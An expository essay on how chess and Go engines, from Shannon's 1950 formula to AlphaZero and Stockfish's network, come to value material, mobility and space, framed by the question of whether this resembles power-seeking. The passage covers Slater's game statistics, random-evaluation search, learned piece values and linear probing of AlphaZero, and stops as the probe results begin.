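# How chess and Go engines learn to value material, mobility and space, and whether this resembles power-seeking

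## How chess and Go engines judge a position

Strong chess and Go engines are programs that choose moves by looking ahead through possible moves and replies and scoring the positions they reach. For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote the scoring rule by hand, based on what players had long taught about the value of extra pieces and of active pieces with room to move. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind published AlphaZero, an engine whose neural network learned to score positions by playing against itself, with only the results of the games as feedback. Researchers have since found information inside such networks that matches the old human concepts. This bears on a worry in AI safety about power-seeking, the idea that systems with very different goals might all come to pursue resources and control because these help with almost any goal. To tell whether a network's high score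 for an extra rook is related to that worry, we first need to understand how engines judge positions.

### Why the rules are not enough

The rules of chess give a value only to a win, a draw and a loss, so they don't make a queen better than a pawn. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) starts from the game theory result that, because chess has no dice or hidden cards, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. In some games, a short calculation shows which outcome applies. In Nim, for example, players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against perfect play.

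Nobody knows such a shortcut for chess, and following every line of play to its end is impractical. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, a move and a reply lead to roughly a thousand positions, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120 lines of play. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division gives about 10^106. Checking every line is even less practical in Go, where the first player can choose among 361 points.

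An engine therefore has to stop early and estimate a position's value using an evaluation function, a rule or network that scores the position without playing the game out. Tree search then carries these estimates back to the present position. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program scores the nine resulting positions. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth the lowest of its three scores. In Shannon's illustration, these values are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1.

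### Shannon's formula

For the evaluation itself Shannon offered a weighted sum of differences between the two sides. With ΔQ standing for the number of White's queens minus the number of Black's, and likewise for the other letters, it comes to this:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

The first five terms count kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights together, and pawns. D, S and I count weak pawns: doubled (two on one file), backward (left behind by its neighbours) and isolated (no friendly pawn on either adjacent file). M is mobility, which Shannon measured as the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 represents checkmate and only has to exceed everything else combined. Shannon called the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates, and acknowledged that any chess principle of this sort probably has counterexamples.

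In one example endgame, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on c6 and pawns on a7, b7, f7, g7 and h7. To compare mobility, we count the moves each side would have if it were that side's turn.

| Term | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kings | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Bishops and knights | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
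| Pawns | 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Weak pawns (a2 is isolated) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Legal moves | 22 | 19 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Total | | | | +0.8 |

White is ahead by 0.8 pawns, but this score counts bad moves as mobility. Seven of Black's 19 moves are knight moves, and all of them are blunders. The knight on c6 guards d8, and if it moves, White's rook can give checkmate there. If it moves to d4, the rook can take it instead. White also has two bad moves, which put the rook where the knight can capture it. Excluding every move that loses a piece or the game to the next reply leaves White with 20 moves and Black with 12, which raises the score to +1.3.

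Shannon recognized this difficulty, and an appendix to the paper lists further terms that a fuller function should have, including one for pieces that are needed for guarding and so have little real mobility. His main remedy, though, was search. A formula like this makes sense only in a quiet position, since in the middle of a queen exchange one side is briefly a queen up, which makes the score meaningless. The program should therefore play out captures and checks before applying the formula.

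### Material, mobility and space

Material is the simplest of the three notions. It is the sum of a side's pieces, weighted by type. *A Chess-Playing Machine*, a popular article by Shannon (1950), describes how players trade material for other advantages, as when Black has enough mobility to make up for a sacrificed pawn. The formula counts ten legal moves as equal to one pawn, which seems to overvalue mobility. If White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, White would have 30 legal moves on a second turn against Black's 20, so the formula puts White one pawn ahead after a single move.

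Mobility means how many moves or squares a side's pieces have available, and engines have counted it in different ways. Shannon's total of legal moves is the crudest. It drops sharply whenever a side is in check, because only a few moves then get the king out of it, and it counts a pointless queen move the same as any other. Stockfish, a free, volunteer-maintained engine that has long been among the strongest, used a finer count while its evaluation was still hand-written. For each knight, bishop, rook and queen, it counted the squares the piece attacked, left out some poor ones such as those guarded by enemy pawns, and looked up a score in a table. In one late version of the code, a knight with no such squares scored −62 in the middle game, in the engine's internal units, and a knight with all eight scored +37. Going from one square to two added 41 units, while going from seven to eight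 added 9, so the penalty for a trapped knight was much larger than the bonus for a very free one.

The Chess Programming Wiki's page *Space* describes space as a loosely defined feature to do with control of squares, above all in the centre. Stockfish defined it more narrowly, as the number of squares on the four central files, from a side's second rank to its fourth, that are safe for that side's knights and bishops. A square counted twice if it was behind one of that side's own pawns. This definition covers the room a side has to regroup behind its own lines and excludes its reach into the enemy's half. The concepts also overlap, as the page relates the mobility term roughly to two of the three elements in the chess master Siegbert Tarrasch's scheme of force, space and time.

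Go has counterparts to all of these, but none fits well. Players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, and a stone stays where it is placed unless the opponent captures it. Stones are the closest thing to material, but they all have the same value, and because the players alternate, the totals differ only through captures and passes. Giving up a few stones is also often the right play. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it. Connected stones share their liberties, and a group with none is removed from the board. Liberties resemble mobility because they count free neighbouring points, but they measure how close a group is to capture. Shannon's M would be nearly useless in Go because both players can usually play on almost all the same empty points.

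Space in chess has two counterparts in Go, territory and influence. Territory is the points that one side has already surrounded. Influence is the strength that stones have over areas still open, such as when a wall of stones faces an empty side of the board. Influence is closer to space in chess because both can bring an advantage later, while territory is already part of the score. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which DeepMind used for AlphaZero, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that only their stones enclose.

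### How AlphaZero works

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one design to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each game.

The network's input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids, called planes. One plane has ones on the squares where the side to move has pawns and zeros elsewhere, and 11 more do the same for its other piece types and the opponent's. Two more planes record repetitions of the position. The stack includes these 14 planes for each of the last eight positions, plus seven for the colour to move, the move number, castling rights and the count of moves without progress, for a total of 119. The input for Go has 17 planes, with two for each of the last eight positions to show each side's stones and one for the colour to play.

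These planes pass through a deep neural network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), which examines the inside of such a network, describes a trunk of 20 blocks. Each block after the first computes an adjustment to the numbers it receives, adds it to them and sets any negative results to zero. Every block outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers, which are the network's activations at that depth.

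The trunk feeds two outputs, called heads. The value head produces a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates the expected result for the player to move. The policy head gives a probability for each of the 4,672 moves the encoding allows. The program then removes the illegal moves and rescales the remaining probabilities.

AlphaZero chooses moves by running a Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. During training, it ran 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts at the present position and follows moves down the tree, preferring those that the policy head rates highly, that have led to good values so far and that earlier simulations have seldom visited. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network there and adds the resulting value to the averages for the moves that led to it. The search's output, π, is the share of visits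 each move received. Older engines take strict minima and maxima, as in Shannon's example, so the error from a single badly misjudged position can reach the root. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging lets the network's errors partly cancel.

Training begins with random parameters, and so with random play. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing moves by search, until the rules supply a result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

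l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value head to predict the actual result of the game. The second trains the policy head to match its move probabilities p to the search's results, so that the network learns to suggest, without searching, the moves that the search found. The third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then plays the next games. For chess, this training took nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialised chips.

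Minimising the squared error in the first term pushes v towards the average result among positions that the network cannot tell apart. If the player to move wins 70 per cent of these positions, draws 20 per cent and loses 10 per cent, the v with the smallest average error is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The network can therefore reduce its error by detecting any feature that correlates with winning in the self-play games, such as an extra rook, whether or not anyone has named it.

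Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge they gave AlphaZero. It has the complete rules, which it uses in the search and to encode positions and moves, and a limit on the length of games. It also has the typical number of legal moves for each game, which is used only to set the amount of random noise that makes self-play explore. This number is the same for every chess position, so it doesn't measure mobility. DeepMind did not give the program piece values, a mobility score, a measure of space, or any other indication that material, mobility or space is desirable.

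Material, mobility and space are not equally easy to compute from the input, though. Material is a weighted count of the ones in the input planes, so a network needs to learn little more than the weights. Mobility requires more computation. To find how far a bishop can move, the network has to follow the diagonals and detect what blocks them. Training the policy head encourages this computation anyway, because the network cannot predict moves well without some information about which moves are possible. Information about mobility could therefore build up in the trunk even if the value head did not use it.

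*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported the final version's results a year later. In 1,000 games against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 engine championship, the program won 155 and lost six. It examined about 60 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler studied thousands of its games and found that it maximised the activity and mobility of its own pieces, restricted the opponent's, and seemed to value material less than other engines did. This is an expert's impression of the play and doesn't show what the network computes.

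### Stockfish before and after its network

Stockfish 8, the opponent in DeepMind's first matches, used a version of Shannon's idea refined over decades. Its evaluation was still a weighted sum, v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) is a list of features of the position s and w is the list of their weights. McGrath and colleagues list the main types of feature: material, imbalance (a correction for particular combinations of pieces), a term for each piece type from pawns to queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. For most of these, Stockfish computed a score for White and a score for Black and took the difference, with separate values for the middle game and the endgame. People chose the features and set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Shannon had anticipated automatic tuning in 1950, when he suggested that a higher-level program could adjust the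 weights according to the results of games.

A person can read in Stockfish 8's code how many points it gives for space. AlphaZero's network has no such line, so researchers have to test whether it contains anything similar. McGrath and colleagues did this using the terms Stockfish 8 uses to score positions as a basis for comparison.

In August 2020, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, using a type of network that came from shogi programs. It runs quickly on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only part of its input, so only that part of the calculation has to be redone. The network raised Stockfish's rating by about 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63 per cent against the old version. The Stockfish team removed the hand-written evaluation altogether in version 16.1, released in 2024.

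The source of any preference in Stockfish's network is harder to trace than in AlphaZero's, which had no human teacher. Stockfish's network first learned from the scores that moderate-depth searches had given to millions of positions. Those scores came from engines with hand-written terms, so human ideas about material and mobility could pass into the network. For version 18, in 2026, the developers instead used more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. But they also added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and in Stockfish 19, later that year, they added features for pairs of pawns. Both additions reflect human choices about what the network should take into account. If one of these newer networks turned out to score mobility highly, it would be hard to say where that had come from.

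### What a queen is worth

Philosophers distinguish final value, which a thing has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has because it helps to bring about something else. Within the game of chess, at least, the result has final value and a queen has only instrumental value. Players want queens because they help win games, and they give one up when it gets in the way. Shannon's popular article includes an example that his proposed machine would solve, in which White sacrifices a rook with check, then the queen with check, and mates with a knight on the third move. A player who valued queens for their own sake would have no use for underpromotion, the rare choice to promote a pawn to a knight, bishop or rook instead of a queen, but AlphaZero's move encoding reserves nine of its 73 planes for it.

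Shannon's formula adds both kinds of value into one sum. The king's 200 points represent the aim of the game and the queen's 9 represent a means to it, but the formula distinguishes them only by size. The machine gives up its queen for mate because 200 is more than 9, and only if the mate is within its search depth. If the mate is further away, the machine treats the queen's 9 points as if they were worth having in themselves.

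A perfect player would not need to value a queen at 9. Shannon imagines two such players who sit down, look at the pieces and immediately agree on the result, because any winning advantage is as good to them as mate in one. They would score every won position +1, whether the winning side was ahead by a queen or a pawn. Piece values are useful to players who cannot see to the end of the game, because these players find it easier to win with an extra queen than with an extra pawn.

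AlphaZero's value head is trained only on the results of games. It has no separate value for a queen. The closest estimate comes from removing the queen from a position and measuring how far the predicted result, v, falls, and this drop varies between positions. In Go, the distinction between winning and the means of winning is less clear, because the rules count territory. But AlphaZero still trains only on the result. Wins by half a point and by fifty points both count as +1, so territory beyond what is needed to win adds nothing to the result that the network learns to predict.

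## Why material and mobility go with winning

AlphaZero's value head learns to predict results, so it can pick up any feature that goes with winning in its training games. Since 1950, researchers had studied which features go with winning and why, first by counting moves in chess masters' games and later by running programs with almost no chess knowledge. Most agreed that players with more mobility win more often, but they disagreed about whether players should therefore try to increase their mobility.

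### Slater's statistics

Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, proposed cutting Shannon's list of features down to three: material, pawn structure and function, which he took to be largely the same as mobility. Eliot Slater was a British psychiatrist, and he used games from master tournaments and matches played between 1914 and the 1930s. To value a type of position, he looked at how the games containing it ended. If White won w of them, Black won b and d ended in draws, then

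f(P) = (w − b)/(w + d + b)

The average result is +1 if White won every game and −1 if Black did. At move 20, it was +0.27 when White had an extra pawn and −0.21 when Black had one. Counting a draw as half a point, +0.27 means White scored about 64 per cent.

An extra pawn was therefore a large advantage, but one side had won material by move 20 in only 98 of 350 games. Slater wanted a measure that registered smaller advantages, so that it could guide a program from move to move, and he chose the number of legal moves, or "degrees of freedom". In 78 games that one side had won by move 40, the average number of legal moves rose for both players as they brought out their pieces and fell as they exchanged them. The winners had more moves throughout, and their lead kept growing.

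Slater then compared f(P) with the mobility advantage, M, in 380 games where material was still level at move 20. (This total is hard to square with the 350 games he gives for material.) The online text of the paper prints M as a plain difference between the players' degrees of freedom, but Slater gives its limits as +1 and −1. That fits a difference divided by the total:

M = (F_W − F_B)/(F_W + F_B)

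Here F_W and F_B are the numbers of legal moves for White and Black. The results lay close to a straight line:

f(P) = 0.086 + 1.658M

Suppose White has 40 legal moves and Black has 30. Then M = (40 − 30)/(40 + 30) = 0.143 and f(P) = 0.086 + 0.237 = 0.32, so White should score about 66 per cent. If mobility is equal, f(P) is still 0.086, presumably because White moves first.

These figures can also be used to check Shannon's guess that ten legal moves are worth a pawn. An extra pawn shifted the value by 0.24, averaged over White and Black. For mobility to produce the same shift, M has to change by 0.24/1.658 = 0.145, or about ten moves if the players have 70 between them. Shannon's weight looked far too high after White's first move, but it was about right by move 20. The linear fit can't be right for very large advantages, because it predicts a certain win at M = 0.55 and keeps rising.

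M was less good at predicting single games. Slater gives his errors in points per hundred games, and his figures fit a scale that counts one point for mistaking a win for a draw and two for mistaking a win for a loss. If wins, draws and losses are equally common, random guesses would give an average error of about 89. Ranking the games by M reduced this to 63, and adding material reduced it to 55. Slater called the efficiency "rather low". But part of the error came from mistakes that the players made after move 20, which no measure of the position could predict. Slater used the notes of the world champion Alexander Alekhine to estimate that these mistakes accounted for close to 40 points per hundred games.

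Slater also measured space, as the number of squares in the opponent's half that a player could stop the opponent from using for at least one move. Space and mobility had a correlation of +0.83, and he concluded that they were nearly identical. That conclusion seems a little strong, since a correlation of 0.83 leaves about 31 per cent of the variation in one unexplained by the other. Stockfish's hand-written space term counted squares on a side's own half of the board, so Slater's figure doesn't apply to it.

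Later studies of human games supported Slater's finding about mobility. Hartmann (1987), in *How to Extract Relevant Knowledge from Grandmaster Games*, analysed 60,177 grandmaster positions and compared four measures of mobility: legal moves, pseudo-legal moves (which may leave the player's own king in check), squares attacked, and distinct squares attacked (which counts a square once even if two pieces attack it). The four measures were closely correlated, which suggests that Slater lost little by using the crudest. Levene and Fenner (2001), in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, report that Hartmann also found a strong correlation between a player's number of choices and the share of games won. They add that Hartmann and his predecessors looked at moves one at a time, and so did not test whether winning correlates with high mobility over several moves in a row. Barthelemy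 (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, also found a correlation between the number of possible moves and the result.

Material and mobility also overlap. On an empty board, averaged over all 64 squares, a knight has 5.25 moves, a bishop 8.75, a rook 14 and a queen 22.75. The ratio is 3:5:8:13, compared with 3:3:5:9 for the textbook piece values. A player who loses a rook usually loses many moves with it, so in a simple count over all games, some of the effect of material would appear to come from mobility. Slater avoided this by fitting his line only to games with level material.

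### Turing's objection

Slater concluded that a computer might play tolerable chess if, apart from immediate tactics, it maximised the difference between its own mobility and its opponent's. He presented the paper at a symposium in London. MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing's *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* records the debate, including an objection from the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing accepted that mobility is a useful measure of who is ahead in normal play, but denied that a player should therefore choose moves to increase it. He compared this reasoning to collecting statistics on the laundry of men in various positions and deciding that the way to get ahead in life is to send many shirts to the wash each week.

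The opening shows how this can go wrong in chess. Suppose both players begin by moving the king's pawn two squares. White can now attack Black's pawn by moving a knight to f3 or the queen to h5. After the knight move, White would have 27 legal moves if it could move again and Black would have 29, so M = −0.04. After the queen move, the numbers would be 39 and 26, so M = 0.20. A program that maximised M would choose the queen move by a wide margin, and by Slater's line that move would be worth more than an extra pawn. Strong players nearly always move the knight. If White brings out the queen, Black can defend the pawn by developing a knight and soon attack the queen, which then has to move again.

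Slater fitted his line to positions that masters reached while trying to win. Masters reject most moves that gain only mobility, so his sample contained few positions that came from such moves. A program that chose moves by their effect on mobility would play them often, and Slater's line is not evidence that they would lead to good results.

Slater took Turing to mean that strategic advantage produces mobility rather than the other way round. He disagreed, replying that an advantage in mobility usually appears several moves before strategic advantage shows in other ways. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that mobility only results from being visibly ahead, but it doesn't prove that mobility is the cause, because well-placed pieces could give a player more moves immediately and a winning attack later. Slater also argued that mobility decides the game, because checkmate leaves the loser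 with no legal moves. But stalemate also leaves a player with no legal moves, and it is a draw because the king is not under attack.

At the symposium, the statistician I. J. Good thought that mobility might be enough for judging strategy but not tactics. He wanted the machine to follow all forceful lines to their end and measure mobility only in the resulting quiet positions. Slater agreed that the program would have to analyse forcing lines. F. L. Stumpers, who had discussed Shannon's paper with the former world champion Max Euwe, said that leading players of the 1920s had shown that mobility and space also bring responsibilities. He mentioned Alekhine's Defence, in which Black moves a knight around the board without gaining any mobility. White's pawns gain space by chasing the knight, but White then has to defend them. Slater attributed the players' lower opinion of mobility to fashion,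 which he thought might change again.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mobility* page, two programs from the time of the 1974 world computer championship, Freedom and Papa, used mobility as the primary term in their evaluation functions. Papa multiplied the ratio of its own moves to its opponent's by the corresponding ratio of squares controlled, then took the logarithm. *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental* (1987) disputes that mobility is fundamental, though it accepts that every common definition of mobility correlates with good positions and eventual wins.

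### Searching with random scores

Masters choose each move for many reasons at once, so more statistics from their games would not have settled this. *Random Evaluations in Chess* (Beal and Smith, 1994) removed all of those reasons by using a program that looked ahead a fixed number of moves and gave each final position a random number. The program passed these numbers back by minimax, the method of taking highest and lowest scores in Shannon's example. Since the numbers had nothing to do with chess, one would expect the chosen moves to be random too.

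The program could detect checkmates within its search, which gave it one unfair advantage over a player who moves at random. Beal and Smith therefore gave its opponent an equally deep search that also recognised finished games but scored every other position as zero. The opponent's moves usually all scored the same, so it picked one at random. In two further versions, both players counted material, and the random numbers only broke ties between positions with equal material. One of these versions also played out captures before counting. *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (Smith, 2000) reprints the experiment with the full results. The table shows the percentage score of the program with random numbers against the one with zeros. A depth of two means one move by each player.

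| Depth | Random numbers only | Material, then random | Material after captures, then random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 61.3 | 55.7 | 85.5 |
| 4 | 96.1 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 63.7 | 97.0 |

Each match had 1,000 games, except the three at depth 5, which had 200, 600 and 200. Using only random numbers, the program won all 200 of its games at depth 5. Results with material were less regular. Beal and Smith connect the swings to whether the depth is odd or even, which determines whose turn it is when the search stops. They awarded games unfinished after 200 moves to the side with more material, but fewer than 5 per cent of games at depth 2 or deeper lasted that long. The program still played far worse than one with even a simple chess evaluation.

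Beal and Smith attribute the effect to mobility. The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.91 for ten numbers and 0.97 for thirty. A position is therefore more likely to lead to a high score if the program has many moves, and to a low score if the opponent does. Shannon's M counts moves only in the positions at the end of the search, but the score that the search derives from random numbers also reflects the choices each side has along the way.

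This result was hard to explain with the existing theory of search. Beal (1999) recalls in *The Nature of Minimax Search* that the simple models he and others used to analyse minimax around 1980 predicted that looking ahead would make evaluations slightly worse. In practice, it nearly always helped. Beal attributed the difference to the fact that neighbouring positions tend to have the same true value, which the models had left out. But this cannot explain why search helps when the scores are random and have no relation to the true values. The early models also gave every position the same number of moves. Levene and Fenner point out that in such a game, random scores would make all moves equally likely to be chosen, so the effect that Beal and Smith found could not occur.

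### The domination theorem

Levene and Fenner worked out mathematically which moves a search with random scores will choose. In the simplest case, the program has two possible moves, A and B, and searches to a depth of two. Move A leaves the opponent with *a* replies, move B leaves *b* replies, and each resulting position gets its own random score. The opponent picks the lowest score, so A is worth the lowest of its *a* scores and B is worth the lowest of its *b* scores. The program chooses the move that is worth more.

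Now take the lowest of all a + b numbers. If it is one of B's, then B is worth less than A and the program chooses A. Ignoring ties, each of the a + b numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, and b of them belong to B, so

P(A) = b/(a + b)

If move A leaves the opponent 10 replies and move B leaves 30, the program chooses A with probability 30/40 = 3/4, even though it doesn't count the replies and the scores contain no information about chess.

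At depth 3 the program's own next choices also matter. Suppose both moves force a single reply, after which the program has 30 options if it played A and 10 if it played B. The program picks the move that leads to the highest of the 40 scores, and that move is A with probability 3/4.

To combine the two effects, suppose the opponent has q replies and the program has m options after each. The best of m random numbers between 0 and 1 exceeds x with probability 1 − xᵐ. The first move is worth more than x only if this happens after every reply, so the probability is (1 − xᵐ)^q. With 10 replies and 10 options after each, the move has an even chance of being worth more than 0.76. This value rises to 0.91 if the program has 30 options instead. With 30 replies and 10 options, it falls to 0.69.

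Levene and Fenner's domination theorem extends this to any depth. Move A dominates move B if, at every later turn within the search, A leaves the opponent no more moves than B does and leaves the program at least as many. If A and B differ in at least one of these numbers, the program is more likely to choose A. The proof assumes that, after a given first move, all positions at the same depth have the same number of legal moves. This isn't true of chess, where a check can leave a player with only one or two replies while a quiet move leaves thirty. Levene and Fenner regard the assumption as a reasonable way of averaging over such differences.

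The theorem does not cover cases where one move restricts the opponent more and the other leaves the program more options. In one of Levene and Fenner's examples, move A leaves the opponent two replies and the program three options after each, while move B leaves the opponent one reply and the program two options. A is slightly more likely to come out best or equal best if the only possible scores are 1 and 2, but B is more likely to if there are three or more possible scores. If the scores can take any value between 0 and 1, the program chooses B 55 per cent of the time. Their paper leaves open the problem of finding a measure of mobility that covers such cases.

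More importantly, the theorem concerns which moves the program will choose, and doesn't prove that mobility wins games. Levene and Fenner assume that a move is better the more it restricts the opponent and the less it restricts the player's own later choices. They call this the mobility assumption, and think it reasonable for chess and for Othello, where players already follow it as a middle-game strategy, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics. Suppose the legal moves of chess stayed the same but the player who gave checkmate lost. The theorem would still hold, because it depends only on the number of moves at each turn, and the proof scores finished games at random too. The program would choose the same moves, and every game they won by checkmate in ordinary chess would now be a loss.

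Showing that a deeper search plays better requires further assumptions, because a move that dominates another at one depth may not do so at a greater depth. Levene and Fenner assume that every move is either good or bad, that good moves leave the program with far more choice later, and that bad moves leave the opponent with far more. Under these assumptions, they show that searching at least two moves deeper improves play, provided the range of possible scores is large enough.

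Evidence that mobility helps in real chess has to come from games. Beal and Smith's matches are better evidence than Slater's statistics because the program with random scores chose moves that tended to increase its options, and it won. This partly answers Turing, who had doubted that anyone could foresee mobility many moves ahead. Their program took account of mobility up to five moves ahead, and its advantage was largest at that depth. But its opponent moved almost at random, and a program that pursued mobility alone might do very badly against a player who can punish an exposed queen.

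### Piece values learned from results

Slater calculated the value of a pawn from the results of games between people. Smith had a program find the values of all the pieces by playing against itself. Two other teams had used machine learning to find piece values in 1986 and 1991, but Smith used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the one that follows it.

The program evaluates a position by adding up the values of its own pieces and subtracting those of its opponent's. It converts the total, v, into a predicted chance of winning:

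P = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

During a game, this produces a series of predictions P₁, P₂, and so on, followed by the actual result. If a prediction turns out to be higher than the one before, the earlier one was probably too low. In the standard form of the method, the program changes its piece values w after the game by

Δw = α Σₜ (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Pₖ

where the result takes the place of the prediction after the last one. The gradient ∇Pₖ measures how much each piece value affected prediction k. The learning rate α sets the size of the changes, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of each correction goes to earlier predictions. Smith used α = 0.05 and λ = 0.95.

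For example, suppose every piece still has its starting value of 1 and the program wins a game a queen ahead. Its last prediction was 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, which is 0.27 below the result. Changing the queen's value changes this prediction at a rate of P(1 − P) = 0.20. The last prediction therefore adds 0.05 × 0.27 × 0.20, or about 0.003, to the queen's value. Over thousands of games, such changes bring the predictions closer to how often each material advantage leads to a win.

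Smith's program played against itself in runs of 10,000 games, with no human games and no starting information about which pieces were better. It searched to a fixed depth, played out captures and chose at random between equally rated moves. At depth 4, it ranked the pieces in roughly the right order within a few hundred games. The table gives the final values, averaged over five runs at each depth and scaled so that a pawn is worth 1.

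| Values | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Learned at depth 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 3.88 | 8.08 |
| Learned at depth 4 | 1 | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 |
| Learned at depth 6 | 1 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 5.08 | 10.68 |

In 2,000-game matches between otherwise identical programs, the values learned at depth 4 scored 58 or 59 per cent against the textbook values, and those learned at depth 6 scored 62 per cent. Smith notes that the best values might differ for a program that considered more than material. The method also produced workable values for shogi, where it had no agreed human scale to reproduce because experts prefer not to put numbers on the pieces.

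Before scaling, a pawn was worth 0.57 on average at depth 4, which corresponds to a 64 per cent chance of winning. Slater's figures for an extra pawn at move 20 average 62 per cent. The close agreement between master games and a simple program's self-play may be partly luck, but in both, an extra pawn is far from a certain win.

The learned values also depended on how well the program played. When Smith had it choose moves at random, it failed to find useful values even after 10,000 games. When it searched one move ahead without playing out captures, it learned slowly and erratically. Smith attributes this to play too poor to turn an advantage into a win consistently. A player with an extra rook wins more often only if they can make some use of it, so a program that learns from results has to play reasonably well before it can learn what a rook is worth.

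In another experiment, Smith let the program learn a separate bonus for each type of piece on each square, treating the left and right halves of the board as mirror images. The knight's bonus was highest in the centre, at 1.45 on d5 and e5, where it can reach eight squares. In the corners, where it can reach two, its bonus was between zero and 0.64. This fits a preference for mobility, although the program had no mobility term. But a knight can also reach eight squares from d4, where its bonus was only 1.29. Mobility explains the rook's bonuses even less well. A rook on an empty board has 14 moves from any square, yet its bonuses ranged from zero on a2 to 1.13 on b7, deep in the opponent's half. The program had evidently learned about attacking chances as well as mobility.

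Smith's program had more help than AlphaZero. Both programs could distinguish the piece types from the start, but Smith also supplied the rule that a position's value is the sum of its pieces' values. In the basic experiment, the program therefore only had to learn five numbers, which can be read directly after training. AlphaZero's network had no such rule, so researchers had to estimate its piece values after training.

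## What probes found in chess networks

McGrath and colleagues looked for anything like material, mobility or space in the activations of AlphaZero's network. Each layer has 16,384 unlabelled activations, so they used probes, simple models trained to predict a human concept from the activations. Their preprint appeared in 2021 and a shorter, partly revised journal version in 2022.

### How a probe works

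McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. It can be a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a side still has both bishops, or a score, such as Stockfish 8's for mobility. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, including separate scores for each side and each stage of the game, and wrote 116 more. For the Stockfish concepts, they focused on the difference between the two sides' scores, adjusted for the stage of the game.

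The positions came from 100,000 human games in the archive of ChessBase, a chess software company. After removing duplicates, the researchers drew 100,000 positions for training the probes and 30,000 for testing them. They ran each position through AlphaZero's network, recorded the activations z at one layer, and calculated the concept's value c separately with ordinary code. The probe predicts c from a weighted sum of the activations:

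g(z) = w·z + b

Here w is a list of 16,384 weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The researchers chose them to minimise

(1/N) Σ (g(z) − c)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

The first term is the average squared error over the N training positions. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a small number λ. This penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, so the probe can use only a small share of the activations and is called a sparse probe. AlphaZero's parameters don't change while the probe is trained.

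McGrath and colleagues deliberately used a simple probe. A large neural network trained on the same activations could learn to calculate mobility itself, as it could from a picture of the board, so its success would be little evidence that AlphaZero had done so.

They scored each probe on the test positions by r², the share of the variation in the concept that the probe accounts for:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

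where c̄ is the concept's average value. Suppose one side's material lead in four positions is −3, −1, 1 and 3 pawns, and the probe predicts −2, −1, 0 and 3. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 20, so r² = 0.9. A probe that always predicted the average would score zero. At r² = 0.75, the typical error is half the standard deviation of the concept itself.

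The input already contains everything needed to calculate mobility, so a high r² doesn't mean that the network has added information about the position. The network can only make mobility easier to extract. For example, a bishop on c1 can reach e3 only if d2 is empty and no friendly piece is on e3. A weighted sum of the input planes can count pieces, but it cannot check that several conditions hold at once. If some layer has an activation that is high whenever the bishop can reach e3, the probe only has to give that activation a weight.

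The study had two main controls. In one, the researchers trained probes on the raw input to see how well a weighted sum of the input alone could predict each concept. In the other, they replaced the concept with random numbers. A probe with 16,384 activations might fit almost anything in its training positions, but probes trained on random targets had an r² of zero on the test positions at every layer. The researchers also probed the network before training, because even random layers give a probe new combinations of the input.

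They repeated the procedure for each of the 20 layers and for many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during a training run of one million steps. The resulting plots show how r² changes with depth and training. A second run from a different random starting point gave very similar plots.

### What the probes could read

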